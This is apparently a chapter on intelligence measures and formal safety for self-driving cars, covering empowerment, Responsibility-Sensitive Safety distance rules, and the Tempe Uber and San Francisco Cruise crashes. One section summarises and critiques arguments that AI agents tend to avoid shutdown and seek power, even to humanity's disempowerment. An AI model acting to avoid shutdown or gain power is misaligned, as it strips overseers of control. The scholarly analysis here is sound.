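Wissner-Gross also told Inside Science that the software "self-determines what its own objective is". This is true in that nobody wrote "raise the pole" into the program, but the researchers made many choices that affected the outcome. They decided which objects the force would act on, and in the cooperation test they set the weights and drag so that pulling together worked far better than pulling alone. A commenter in *link causal entropic forces* thought the labels mattered too, because one could run the simulation, see where the discs ended up, and only then call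 one a tool and another food.

The time horizon is perhaps the most important choice. Wissner-Gross and Freer found that interesting behaviour appeared only when the horizon was longer than the system's natural timescale, for example, the time the pole takes to swing through half a circle. The force also had to be strong enough to overcome the system's own energy, such as the energy needed to lift the pole.

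Suppose a car can either stay in a car park with 20 free spaces or enter a single-lane tunnel that takes two minutes to drive through and leads to the city centre. The car park offers more possible futures over a horizon of one minute, but the tunnel offers more over an hour. An engineer who sets the horizon therefore in effect chooses the car's destination.

### Groups and passengers

*The entropic basis of collective behaviour* (2014) applies these ideas to a group whose members choose between branches of a tree of future options. The model's rule spreads the members evenly over the options at the ends of the branches. If the group might be in either of two worlds with different trees, the number of members who choose a given branch follows a mixture of two binomial distributions, the kind that describes the number of heads in repeated tosses of a biased coin.

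For example, ten drivers may come to a fork where one road leads to three destinations and the other to one. If each driver is equally likely to go to any of the four destinations, each takes the first road with probability ¾. Suppose that road is equally likely to be the left or the right one, and an observer doesn't know which. The observer will usually see most of the cars go the same way. They split five and five only about 6 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent if each driver tossed a fair coin. The drivers seem to be following one another, although none of them is copying anybody.

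*Entropically Driven Agents* (2025) describes how an agent could navigate by estimating the path entropy around it and moving in directions where it increases. It recalls earlier work in which populations of such agents arranged themselves into spatial patterns. People often assume that organised movement requires individuals who can plan ahead, so these patterns are a warning against judging intelligence by appearance.

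Instead of keeping its own options open, a machine could try to keep a person's options open. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) defines a person's empowerment given the way a robot behaves. The original definition fixes the whole sequence of actions in advance, like a driver who plans ten seconds of steering and then closes her eyes. This one lets the person watch what happens and react. It counts influence over the whole path instead of only the final state, and has an upper limit of

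T × log₂(number of actions available to the person),

where T is the number of times the person can act.

A passenger who can press one of four buttons three times during a ride has at most 3 × log₂ 4 = 6 bits. If the car ignores the buttons, she has none. The measure fits the ordinary idea of assistance quite well, because the car doesn't need to know where she wants to go as long as it responds to her. But it doesn't distinguish useful options from useless ones. A car that always drove her to the same place could still give her 6 bits by letting her choose between 64 colours of cabin light.

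### Pedestrians, off switches and other drivers

Keeping options open makes some crashes less likely. A car that stays away from walls and avoids getting boxed in has more ways to respond if something goes wrong. A driver who leaves a large gap to the car ahead keeps options open in the same way.

By contrast, stopping for a pedestrian can reduce a car's empowerment. Suppose that in five seconds the car could reach any of eight places by driving on, but could only stay where it is or creep forward if it stopped. Stopping would cut its empowerment from 3 bits to 1. If empowerment is calculated an hour ahead, a ten-second wait barely reduces it, but hitting the pedestrian may not reduce it much either. Hitting a concrete bollard would wreck the car, but it might still be able to drive after hitting a person. Empowerment strongly favors stopping only if somebody has included the police or the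 pedestrian's own future in the model.

Shutdown is the extreme case, because a machine that is off has no options. In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues proved several theorems about this. The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, explains them with an agent that can enter one of two rooms or a state in which it stays off forever. Whatever values the agent places on these states, if we rearrange those values among the states in every possible way, at least as many arrangements favour entering a room as favour shutdown. For example, a taxi might be able to end the day in one of three districts or switched off at the depot. Of the 24 ways to rank these four endings, 18 put a district first.

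Thorstad replies with a thought experiment in which engineers replace the off state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, where it does things like count sheep. If the taxi could end up counting sheep in nine different ways, nine of its twelve possible endings would be in Dreamland, and by the same argument most taxis would go there. If we object that no sensible agent would treat nine ways of counting sheep as nine separate reasons to go there, then we can't infer much about shutdown from the number of states either. As with the radio's eight stations, the result depends on how finely somebody divides up the states. Thorstad adds that an agent acts on the values it actually has, so rearranging them doesn't directly show what it will do.

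Some researchers argue more broadly that power is useful for almost any goal, so capable AI systems will tend to seek it even if nobody wants them to. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney (2025) partly agrees. An agent with randomly generated goals is more likely than not to choose a position that offers everything another does and more, because the best option in the smaller set is still available. Survival and free information roughly fit this description. But most real choices open some options and close others, and Tarsney proves that no complete ranking by power can predict what agents with unknown goals will prefer. For example, an agent facing four outcomes might be able to either rule one out and leave the other three equally likely, or give one a probability of ½ and the rest 1/6 each. An agent that dislikes only one outcome does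 better by ruling it out, while an agent that likes only one does better by raising its probability. Tarsney thinks the argument predicts more about agents with a good chance of nearly absolute power. Dmitri Gallow, whom he quotes, warns that some definitions of power make the claim true but uninteresting. Thorstad objects that agents don't pursue everything that would be useful to them. Money would help him with many of his goals, but it doesn't follow that he would rob a bank if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. To predict a catastrophe, one would have to show that AI systems would want power enough to accept the permanent disempowerment of humanity.

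One agent's power doesn't always reduce another's. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza together who are so deferential that each would accept any toppings another suggested. Each of them has complete power over the order. But he thinks that when people want different things and won't defer, one person's power does at least partly reduce another's.

Roads are often like this. If two cars are heading for one gap, the car that takes it has 2 bits and the one it shuts out has 1. The total is the same whichever car goes first, so it can't be used to decide who should give way. Bad driving can also raise the total, for example when a car gains 2 bits by making a cyclist brake and the cyclist loses 1.

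A count of futures doesn't show whether any of them is safe, either. A car that could end up in 30 different places scores 4.9 bits even if 29 of them are wrecks, while a car parked safely with its engine off scores 0. Guarantees about reachable states instead require that the car always has at least one way to avoid causing a crash, and some engineers write these guarantees into rules for safe distance.

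## A rule for safe distance: safety as a limit on future states

Engineers can list the future states a car must stay out of, instead of counting the ones open to it. In 2017, researchers at Mobileye, an Intel-owned maker of driver-assistance systems, did this with a set of rules they named Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). Like the control-based definitions of intelligence, RSS is about which future states a car brings about. But it only determines whether the car is following the rules at any moment, without setting a destination or giving a score.

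### "Always" and "eventually"

The destination is missing because arriving and staying safe are different kinds of goal. In Sifakis's terms, arrival is a transient goal, like charging a battery to 80 per cent, and safety is an invariant goal, like keeping a bank balance above zero. Temporal logic, a notation for statements about time, has a symbol for each kind: □ means "always" and ◇ means "eventually". A good trip to the airport satisfies both

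□(no collision) and ◇(at the airport).

Neither condition implies the other. A car that never leaves the garage can satisfy the first forever but never satisfy the second, while a car that knocks down a cyclist and drives on can still reach the airport. A car that has driven 19 of the 20 kilometres without a collision has nearly arrived, but it could still collide with something in the last kilometre.

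The two conditions also need different evidence. One arrival proves that the car eventually reached its destination. No number of safe trips can prove that the car will always be safe, though a single collision disproves it. To guarantee the invariant, a designer needs an argument that covers moments nobody has observed yet.

In *A Rational Agent Controlling an Autonomous Vehicle* (2017), Fernandes, Custodio and colleagues gave an argument of this kind for a toy taxi on a grid. Their software checked every possible run of the taxi's decision program and confirmed that when a crash was unavoidable, the taxi always chose an obstacle that would do little damage to the taxi, if there was one. The proof does not cover harm to pedestrians.

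### Never causing an accident

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, thought that "never collide" was too much to ask. A car in the middle lane of a busy motorway can't stop the cars around it from driving into it, and it could avoid such situations only by staying in the car park. They settled for a weaker invariant, that the car never causes an accident. They based it on the duty of care, the legal principle that people should take reasonable care when their actions could harm others, and expressed it in five rules:

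1. Never run into the car ahead.
2. When changing lanes, leave other drivers enough room.
3. Don't force your way through just because you have priority.
4. Take extra care where something blocks the view.
5. Prevent any crash you can, as long as this doesn't cause a different one.

"On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars" argues for proving safety mathematically because road testing is slow. It estimates that human drivers have about one fatal accident per million hours of driving, and that showing a car was a thousand times safer would take around 30 billion miles of testing. The testing would have to start again whenever somebody changed the planning software.

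### How much room to leave

The first rule becomes a formula for the gap between two cars in the same lane. Suppose the front car suddenly brakes at the maximum rate assumed for it. The rear car takes a response time ρ (rho) to react and, in the worst case, accelerates at its maximum rate a throughout that time. It then brakes at a rate b that its makers can rely on.

During the response time, the rear car travels v_r ρ + ½aρ², where v_r is its initial speed, and it ends up going at v_r + aρ. Braking from that speed takes another (v_r + aρ)²/(2b). The front car, which starts at speed v_f and brakes at no more than B, needs at least v_f²/(2B) to stop. The gap has to cover the difference:

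d_min = v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)²/(2b) − v_f²/(2B),

or zero if this comes out negative.

Two cars are travelling at 25 m/s (90 km/h) when the front car brakes at 8 m/s². The rear car accelerates at 3 m/s² during its 1-second response time, then brakes at 4 m/s². It travels 26.5 metres before braking and 98 metres while braking, and the front car travels 39.1 metres before stopping, so the safe gap is 85.4 metres. Assuming instead that the front car brakes at no more than 6 m/s², it needs 52.1 metres to stop, and the safe gap falls to 72.4 metres.

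The table shows how much the gap depends on each assumption. The last column gives the number of cars one lane could carry per hour if each car were 4.5 metres long and kept exactly this gap.

| Assumption changed | Safe gap at 25 m/s | Cars per lane per hour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.4 m | 1,000 |
| Front car brakes at no more than 6 m/s² | 72.4 m | 1,170 |
| Response time of 0.5 s | 61.6 m | 1,360 |
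| Rear car brakes at 6 m/s² | 52.8 m | 1,570 |
| Front car could stop dead | 124.5 m | 700 |

The formula compares only the cars' starting and final positions. This is enough when the front car brakes harder than the rear car, because after their speeds become equal, the front car is slower and the gap shrinks until both have stopped. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or at the end.

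Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019) found in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* that the formula's gap isn't enough when the rear car has the better brakes. If the rear car brakes at 8 m/s² and the front car at 4 m/s², with everything else as before, the formula gives a safe gap of zero, since the rear car would stop first. But the rear car would gain 9.6 metres on the front car before their speeds matched, so it would hit the front car if the gap were smaller than that. Koopman and colleagues added a term for this case.

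### From one moment to the next

A safe gap now doesn't by itself guarantee that the car will be safe in a minute. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues used induction to prove that a car that starts safe will be safe at the next stage, and at every stage after that. They call a situation dangerous if the gap is smaller than d_min.

The rear car sets off only when the gap is safe. The cars can't collide while the gap stays safe, because they would have to come dangerously close before touching. If the gap becomes dangerous, the rear car must brake at a rate of at least b once the response time is over, and d_min leaves exactly enough room for this. The rear car keeps braking until the gap is safe again or it has stopped, and if it has stopped, it mustn't start again until the gap is safe. The same reasoning then applies the next time the gap becomes dangerous.

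In *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), the computer scientist Ichiro Hasuo considers this step the main achievement because it turns a question about the future into a check on present speeds and positions. The check also works when many cars are nearby, since the car calculates a separate limit for each one and obeys the strictest. If the car ahead would allow it to speed up but a merging van requires it to brake at 2 m/s², it brakes at 2 m/s². *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) explains that a situation is dangerous only when both the lengthways and the sideways distances are too small, so cars side by side in separate lanes don't count as dangerous.

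*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) checked part of the mathematics by computer, using KeYmaera X, a program for proving statements about moving systems, to confirm that cars following the lengthways rule don't collide. The paper also derived code from the verified model and tested it in simulation. The proof removes doubts about the algebra, but a real car may still behave differently from the model.

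### Reachable sets and barrier functions

Reachable sets are a more general way to guarantee an invariant than RSS. The reachable set of a road user contains every position it could be in at a given time, within the limits on its movement. A car that starts at 25 m/s and may do anything between holding its speed and braking at 8 m/s² will be 34 to 50 metres further along after two seconds. A planner can calculate these sets for everyone nearby and accept only a path that avoids them all and ends in a safe stop. But the sets grow quickly. A pedestrian who can run at 5 m/s could be anywhere within 15 metres after three seconds, which is enough to block most streets. *Generating Comfortable, Safe and Comprehensible Trajectories for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic* (2018) describes how Althoff and colleagues keep the sets manageable by leaving out behaviour that would make the other road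 user solely responsible for an accident. Their method guarantees that the car won't cause a collision in the next second or two.

Control barrier functions guarantee an invariant by keeping a number from falling below zero. An engineer chooses a function h of the car's state that is positive when the car is safe and zero at the limit. The controller may then choose only actions for which

rate of change of h ≥ −αh,

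where α is a positive constant. If α is 0.5 per second and the margin h is 10 metres, the margin may shrink by at most 5 metres per second. When h is 2 metres, it may shrink by only 1 metre per second, and when h is zero, it may not shrink at all. The gap by itself would be a poor choice for h, because a car doing 25 m/s could be 20 metres behind a stopped lorry, with a positive h and no chance of stopping. The amount by which the gap exceeds the RSS distance works better. Without the response time, this is

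h = gap − v_r²/(2b) + v_f²/(2B).

If the rear car brakes at b and the front car at β, h changes at the rate v_f(1 − β/B). This rate is never negative when β ≤ B, so the rear car always has a permitted action. A car using RSS can drive normally until the margin is gone and then brake at b, whereas a car using a barrier function slows down gradually as the margin shrinks.

### A clever driver with a simple supervisor

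The software that drives a modern car is too complex for anyone to prove that it always follows such rules. Hasuo recommends the simplex architecture, an older design from control engineering. An advanced controller, perhaps a neural network, drives the car and manages comfort, speed and fuel use. A simple controller performs only the safe responses, such as braking at b. A decision module checks the RSS conditions and switches to the simple controller when the car is about to violate them.

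The guarantee then depends only on the decision module and the simple controller. It is the same however well the advanced controller drives, though a bad one would make the car brake much more often. An assessor checking the guarantee therefore learns very little from how well the car reaches its destinations.

Each RSS rule covers one kind of scenario and needs its own proof, and there are a huge number of scenarios. In a scenario without a rule, the car has to rely on the skill of its advanced controller. Hasuo thinks a partial set of rules is still worth having, because a rule stays proved once someone has proved it.

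### When the assumptions fail

The guarantee also depends on what other road users do. Hasuo compares it to a contract, in which each driver respects certain limits and may count on the others to respect them too. Suppose a car follows at 72.4 metres, a distance calculated on the assumption that the car in front can't brake harder than 6 m/s². If the front car brakes at 8 m/s², in the worst case the rear car is still doing 37 km/h when they collide.

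Koopman and colleagues list many ways for this to happen. The driver in front may have fitted better brakes or stickier tyres, or a falling boulder may stop the car. The rear car may brake worse than its makers expected because its brakes are hot or wet, or because it is on ice while the front car is on cleared road. In their most extreme example, the front car slides down one side of an icy valley and up the other, then slides back and hits the car behind it at the bottom.

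Planning for the worst case everywhere isn't practical. Koopman and colleagues calculated safe gaps for two cars travelling at 25 m/s under different braking conditions, and the gaps ranged from 1.4 metres to 727 metres. The largest gap is for a car on ice following a car whose braking has no upper limit.

Koopman and colleagues suggested dividing the operational design domain into many small ones, such as "flat, dry motorway at 55 miles per hour" or "bridge in near-freezing weather", each with its own limits and its own proof. The car would switch between them as conditions changed. It might use the weather forecast to prepare for ice, or slow right down when a ball rolls into the street, since a child may follow. The car could then keep shorter gaps on dry roads, but it could still choose the wrong domain. Koopman and colleagues admit that this may seem only to move the uncertainty elsewhere,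 but argue that it is easier to handle in the new form. Their optimism about the solution is less convincing than their account of the problems, because Intel paid for the work and employed Weast, one of the group.

The proof also assumes that the rear car measures speeds and distances correctly, but perception failures have contributed to real crashes. If the rear car's sensors measure the front car's speed as 25 m/s when it is 20, the rear car will keep a gap of 85.4 metres when it needs 99.5.

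Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues treat sensing as a separate problem, which engineers can test on recorded data. Their design uses at least two independent subsystems to detect each object. If each subsystem misses something dangerous once in 100,000 hours, and the failures are unrelated, both will fail in the same hour only once in ten billion hours. They conclude that about 100,000 hours of recordings would be enough to test the subsystems separately. This is far less data than testing them together would take, but the advantage disappears if the failures are related. Heavy rain, for example, can degrade cameras and laser sensors at the same time.

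### Long gaps and slow traffic

More cautious assumptions strengthen the safety guarantee but let fewer cars through per hour. At 25 m/s, the two-second rule gives a gap of 50 metres, which allows about 1,650 cars per lane per hour, compared with 1,000 for a gap of 85.4 metres. Other drivers are also likely to move into a long gap, and the car then has to drop back again.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledged this trade-off and wanted regulators to set the values. These could be less demanding for a robotic car, because it reacts faster than a person. Hasuo quotes an example with a response time of 0.3 seconds and acceleration of 2 m/s², which would reduce the safe gap to about 50 metres, the same as under the two-second rule. So RSS doesn't have to slow traffic, but avoiding this depends on quick reactions and optimistic assumptions about how hard other cars will brake.

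Mobileye's *Vision Zero* (2019) went further, promising in its subtitle to eliminate accidents "without Compromising Traffic Throughput". Its guarantee covers roads where everyone complies with RSS. *Safe Arrival Scheduling at Constraint Waypoints in UAM Corridors* (2026), which applies the same distance rule to aircraft in urban air corridors, accepts the formal assurance of safety but warns that RSS guarantees nothing about traffic flow.

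The gaps are also long because the basic rule allows only braking. *ScenePilot* (2026) notes that a car which can't brake in time may still be able to steer clear. A car travelling at 25 m/s needs 39 metres to stop, even if it brakes at 8 m/s². If it instead accelerates sideways at 4 m/s², it moves over by 2 metres in one second, while travelling 25 metres forward. Hasuo mentions an extension of RSS that permits swerving and therefore shorter gaps. But the car needs an empty space to swerve into, and swerving uses some of the tyres' grip, which leaves less for braking.

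### Blame and harm

A promise that a car will never cause an accident is a promise that it will never be to blame for one. Hasuo explains that this appeals to manufacturers because uncertainty about liability is one of the things holding the industry back. If everyone accepted the rules, a company whose car had followed them wouldn't be liable for a crash.

Passengers also care about how likely they are to be hurt, whoever is at fault. Suppose one model of car has two injury crashes per million kilometres, both its own fault, and another has six, all the fault of other drivers. Only the second keeps the RSS promise never to cause a crash, but most people would be wiser to ride in the first. A car could easily get a record like the second model's by braking hard for harmless objects such as paper bags. Other cars would sometimes run into the back of it, and under the first rule they would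 be at fault for following too closely.

The fifth rule requires a car to avoid any accident it can, whoever is at fault, which narrows the gap between avoiding blame and preventing harm. Fault also depends partly on custom. According to *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021), RSS permits assertive driving but forbids aggressive driving, and the line between them depends on what a society accepts.

### What the standards contain

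Standards bodies have adopted the idea of agreed assumptions more readily than the distance formula. The professional association IEEE published standard 2846 in 2022. It lists the reasonably foreseeable behaviour of other road users that developers have to consider in a set of traffic scenarios. IEEE's working group states that the standard doesn't cover errors of perception and prediction or guarantee the safety of the whole system.

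A guide to applying the standard came out in April 2025, and IEEE (2026) reported an amendment in May 2026 that covers more scenarios and road users. The working group's eight active voting members include Waymo, Zoox and Nvidia, but not Mobileye or Intel. China came closer to adopting RSS itself. Intel (2019) announced that the country's industry alliance for intelligent transport had approved a proposal to base a standard on it, and Mobileye lists the resulting standard as number 0116-2019.

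The United Nations adopted rules for automated driving systems in June 2026, which the database GlobalAutoRegs records as Regulation No. 185. According to UN News (2026), a system must perform at least as well as a competent human driver. The rules emphasize monitoring and a safety case (a structured argument that the vehicle is safe enough) over pass-or-fail tests. The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) found no single performance threshold in the draft of a parallel UN regulation. A manufacturer could include an RSS proof in its safety case but would need separate evidence that the car's sensors work.

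### Simulated crashes in 2026

An earlier UN regulation, for automated lane keeping, judges a system against a model of a careful and competent driver. Xiao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles*, used this idea to assign blame for simulated crashes. They trained one car to provoke collisions with a driving system, then replayed each collision with that car on the same path and a reference driver controlling the brakes in place of the system. If the reference driver avoided the crash, they blamed the system. The table gives the percentage of crashes blamed on the system under each of three reference models.

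| Traffic | UN model | Japanese model | RSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| City streets | 88.7 | 79.7 | 97.1 |
| Chinese motorways | 76.4 | 63.8 | 80.9 |
| German roundabouts | 57.5 | 52.0 | 70.7 |

On city streets, 73.8 per cent of the crashes were the system's fault under all three models, and 2.2 per cent were not its fault under any of them. For the remaining 24 per cent, the result depended on the model. The figure of 97.1 per cent also doesn't show that RSS would prevent nearly all crashes. When Xiao and colleagues generated the collisions with a different program, RSS braking avoided only 6.1 per cent of them, because that program mostly produced crashes that no driver could have prevented. The reference drivers could only brake, and the tests included no pedestrians or cyclists.

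The RSS distance can also serve as a warning signal. *Which Trajectory Is Safer?* (2026) examined a collision, drawn from a collection of accident scenarios, in which the cars touched at 4.0 seconds. A risk score based on RSS peaked at 3.1 seconds, while one based on the time left before a collision stayed at zero throughout. But the RSS score also rose during a near miss, and the paper describes it as insensitive to whether a collision happens.

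None of these experiments compared the accident rates of cars with and without RSS on real roads. Simulation can't easily replace that comparison, because its results depend on how the simulated drivers behave. *Counterfactual Closing-Acceleration Risk* (2026) ran 4,200 simulations in which a leading car braked and another car followed. In a pilot run with a standard model of the following driver, the cars never collided, because the simulated driver kept very large gaps. The simulations became informative only once they included drivers who followed as closely as some real people do.

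## Two crashes: Tempe 2018 and San Francisco 2023

After a real crash, investigators can examine what the car's sensors recorded and how its software responded, without having to assume how other drivers would behave. Two crashes have unusually full public records of this kind. In March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona. In October 2023, a driverless taxi from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran over a woman in San Francisco moments after another car hit her, then dragged her along the street.

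### Tempe: a pedestrian with no history

Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across Mill Avenue at about ten at night, where there was no crossing. The car, a Volvo with Uber's driving system, was travelling at the speed limit of 72 km/h. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents without assigning blame, reconstructed what the system did. The table follows the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

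| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between the next lane and stationary |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
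| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, on course for a collision |

The sensors detected Herzberg early enough, when she was about 107 metres away, but the software had trouble predicting where she would go. It based its predictions on an object's past positions and on a typical goal for objects of that class. For example, it generally expected a vehicle in a traffic lane to follow the lane. It assigned no goal to unknown objects, so it treated them as stationary.

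Whenever the classification changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions, and it could not calculate speed from a single position. If a pedestrian is 4 metres from the car's lane at one moment and 2.5 metres from it a second later, at that speed she will enter it in less than two seconds. Software that has just relabelled her cannot predict this, because it uses only the 2.5-metre measurement.

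The system never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. Even if it had, it might not have predicted that she would cross the road, because it assigned no goal to pedestrians who were away from a crossing. It could predict that they would cross only if it tracked their movement for long enough without changing their classification.

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the car's software classified Herzberg as a stationary object and planned a path to the right of her. She kept walking, and 0.3 seconds later the car no longer had room to pass her on that side.

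### A second without braking

By then the system had correctly predicted a collision, but it still didn't brake. Uber's engineers had defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 m/s², or braking that built up faster than 5 m/s³. In an emergency, the software suppressed braking for one second to allow time for it to check that the hazard was real or for the operator to take over. The engineers were worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently.

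The car didn't warn the operator when the one-second delay began. When the delay ended, the car would brake if braking within the limits could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it would sound an alert and slow down gradually, because the engineers hadn't designed it to brake hard just to make a crash less severe. The alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, and the car hit Herzberg at 63 km/h.

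The recorded speeds allow a rough estimate of how other braking designs would have changed the crash. The car was about 22 metres from Herzberg when the suppression began. Police tests found that it could slow down at 9 m/s² on that road, so it could have stopped in 21 metres if the brakes had acted instantly. With a delay of 0.2 seconds, it would have hit her at about 23 km/h. Removing just the one-second pause would have lowered the impact speed only to about 56 km/h, because Uber also limited how fast braking could build up, and the car needed 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s².

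The Volvo also had a factory-fitted emergency brake that could detect pedestrians, but it was inactive whenever Uber's system was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the car's brake module could not choose between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. With the factory system active, the car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 16 km/h in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, but a British test centre, Thatcham Research, got broadly similar results on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle.

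### San Francisco: a front impact read as a side impact

The main evidence on the second crash comes from two firms that Cruise hired. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which also acted for General Motors, wrote a report, and the engineering consultancy Exponent wrote a technical analysis. Cruise filed both with the California Public Utilities Commission in January 2024, with confidential passages blacked out (Cruise, 2024).

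A woman was crossing 5th Street against the signal and stopped in the left of two lanes. A Nissan with a human driver hit her at 35 km/h without braking. The Cruise car was beside it in the right lane, doing 28 km/h. It had tracked the woman and the Nissan correctly, and the paths it predicted for them were consistent with a collision. But its planning software checked only whether the woman or the Nissan would get in the Cruise car's way, and did not account for what might happen if they hit each other.

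The Nissan carried the woman along for 1.7 seconds and threw her into the right lane, where she landed 0.78 seconds before the Cruise car reached her. Exponent calculated that the car had to start braking by that moment to avoid her. It started braking 0.25 seconds before impact and hit her at 30 km/h. Exponent thought a reasonable human driver probably couldn't have avoided her either, since people take 1.1 to 1.6 seconds to respond even to hazards they expect.

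A human driver would probably have behaved differently after the impact. The car's software had to work out which side of the car had been hit, which it did by checking where nearby objects had been just before. The laser sensors could then detect only the woman's raised leg, which was bent out towards the next lane, so the software placed her beside the car when she was in front of it. The car would have made an emergency stop after a front impact, but for a side impact Cruise's engineers had specified that it should pull over in the outermost lane, away from traffic.

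The car braked to a halt 1.8 seconds after hitting the woman, stayed still for less than a tenth of a second and set off again. It was already in the outermost lane, but its map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software didn't treat the spot as a place to stop. The car dragged her about 6 metres and reached 12 km/h. Her feet and lower legs were visible to one of its cameras the whole time. The software briefly detected them but didn't classify or track them.

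The car stopped because of another error. Its left rear wheel had turned by a different amount from the others, and the software treated this as a malfunction that required an immediate stop. Exponent wrote that an alert human driver would have noticed hitting something and wouldn't have driven on without finding out what it was.

### Too little intelligence, or the wrong destination

Arguably, neither car was intelligent enough. Both had a false picture of their surroundings, and a more accurate one would probably have prevented the worst of the harm. After the Tempe crash, Uber changed its software to keep an object's past positions when the object's label changed, and to allow for pedestrians crossing the road outside marked crossings. When Uber simulated the crash with the new version, the car recognised Herzberg 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and braked in time. The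 NTSB estimated that an attentive human would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice her and start to respond.

But the factory emergency brake, which might have saved her, was far less intelligent than Uber's system by most definitions in this field. It couldn't follow a route or stop at a traffic light, and it would be near the bottom of Albus's scale from thermostats to Einstein. Better prediction also wouldn't have changed the last 1.2 seconds, when the software had correctly forecast the collision but its own rules kept it from braking.

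A score based on reaching destinations would hardly have shown the problem. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. If each arrival is worth 12.3 bits, as in the airport example, one fatal failure would lower the average by about 0.0002 bits.

The Cruise car is better described as having steered competently towards the wrong state. It chose a manoeuvre, set off and kept moving even though resistance from the woman's body was strong enough to trigger the traction control. Its robustness to that resistance was a fault, as it is in Kennaway's cruise control when the driver brakes.

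We can also see the difference between the crashes by comparing each car with one that did nothing. In Tempe, doing nothing meant holding the same course and speed. The car did nearly that, so it had almost no effect on the outcome. In San Francisco, doing nothing after the first stop would have been much better than pulling over. A measure based on expected utility would give pulling over a negative score, but Yudkowsky's optimisation power can't be negative.

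"The wrong state" could mean that the car had a bad goal or a false belief, a distinction Yudkowsky and Soares would make. Moving out of traffic after a crash is a reasonable goal, and the car would have made an emergency stop if it had located the woman correctly. So this was also largely a failure to model the world. Calling the manoeuvre competent is generous, since the car was already in the lane it was trying to reach.

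Still, the rule for pulling over wasn't entirely reasonable. Suppose blocking a lane does 1 unit of harm and dragging someone does 10,000. After hitting a person, the car should move only if the chance that the person is underneath is less than one in 10,000. A glimpse of one leg is very weak evidence for that much confidence. Even without improving the car's perception, engineers could have required it to stay put until somebody had checked.

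### Scoring an error by what it does to the plan

Most measures of perception count how many objects the software finds and how accurately it places and labels them. They can treat missing a parked car behind as just as serious as missing one ahead. Li and Yang (2023), in *Transcendental Idealism of Planner*, proposed scoring an error by how much it distorts the car's choice between actions. (The title refers to Kant's view that we know objects only as our own faculties present them.)

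They treat the planner, the software that chooses the car's path, as maximising expected utility (EU). Let p be the true situation, q the situation as perception reports it, a* the best action given the truth, and a any alternative. The planner's preference for a* in the reported situation is

ξ(q) = EU(a*, q) − EU(a, q),

and ξ(p) is the same difference in the true situation. The score is the largest loss of preference that the error causes:

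score = the minimum, over all alternatives a, of ξ(q) − ξ(p).

A score of zero means that no alternative has gained on the best action. The more negative the score, the worse the error.

In one of Li and Yang's examples, a car 2 metres wide is driving down the middle of a road 6 metres wide, with a traffic cone near the left edge. Driving on is worth 0 if the car misses the cone and −10 if it hits it. Braking hard is worth −5 either way, so driving on is better by 5. If perception wrongly puts the cone in the car's path, driving on seems worse by 5. That is a change of −10, which is the error's score. Placing the cone near the right edge would be a bigger mistake in metres, but it would score 0 because the car would still pass the cone safely. Li and Yang call the part of an error that affects the choice "planning-critical" and the rest "planning-invariant".

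The score can also rank errors in an unexpected order. In one example, a car at 50 km/h needs about 30 metres to stop and fails to detect a stationary obstacle. Missing an obstacle 30 metres ahead was scored as worse than missing one 20 metres ahead, because the car would have hit the nearer one anyway. This ranking makes sense if all collisions are equally bad, but a car that detects the nearer obstacle can brake and hit it more slowly. The score reflects that benefit only if the planner's utilities do. Uber's rule against braking hard just to make a crash less severe ignored the same benefit.

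Li and Yang checked the score against human judgement by having ten drivers say which perception error was worse in each of 258 pairs of real driving scenes. When the new score disagreed with a standard detection score, the drivers agreed with the new score 82 per cent of the time. When it disagreed with an earlier measure, based on how much an error changed the car's planned path, they agreed with the new score 61 per cent of the time. The earlier measure can mislead because a long detour round a cone that isn't there does less harm than a slight swerve into a real one.

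The scores can be compared only between tests that use the same planner, which engineers have to verify separately. Since 2023, many developers have moved towards networks that turn camera images directly into a path, and these may have no separate list of objects to score. Li and Yang applied their method to a learned planner by using the probability it assigned to each path in place of a utility, but that planner still worked from detected objects.

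Applied to Tempe, the method identifies the prediction of Herzberg's path as the important error. If braking hard is worth −1 and hitting a pedestrian −10,000, then at 2.5 seconds before impact, braking was really better than driving on by 9,999. But the software classified Herzberg as a bicycle and predicted that she would continue along the next lane, so driving on seemed better by 1. The error scores −10,000. If the software had predicted her movement across the road, the score would have been close to zero even with the wrong label. The label did harm because the software used it to predict her path and to decide whether to keep her past positions.

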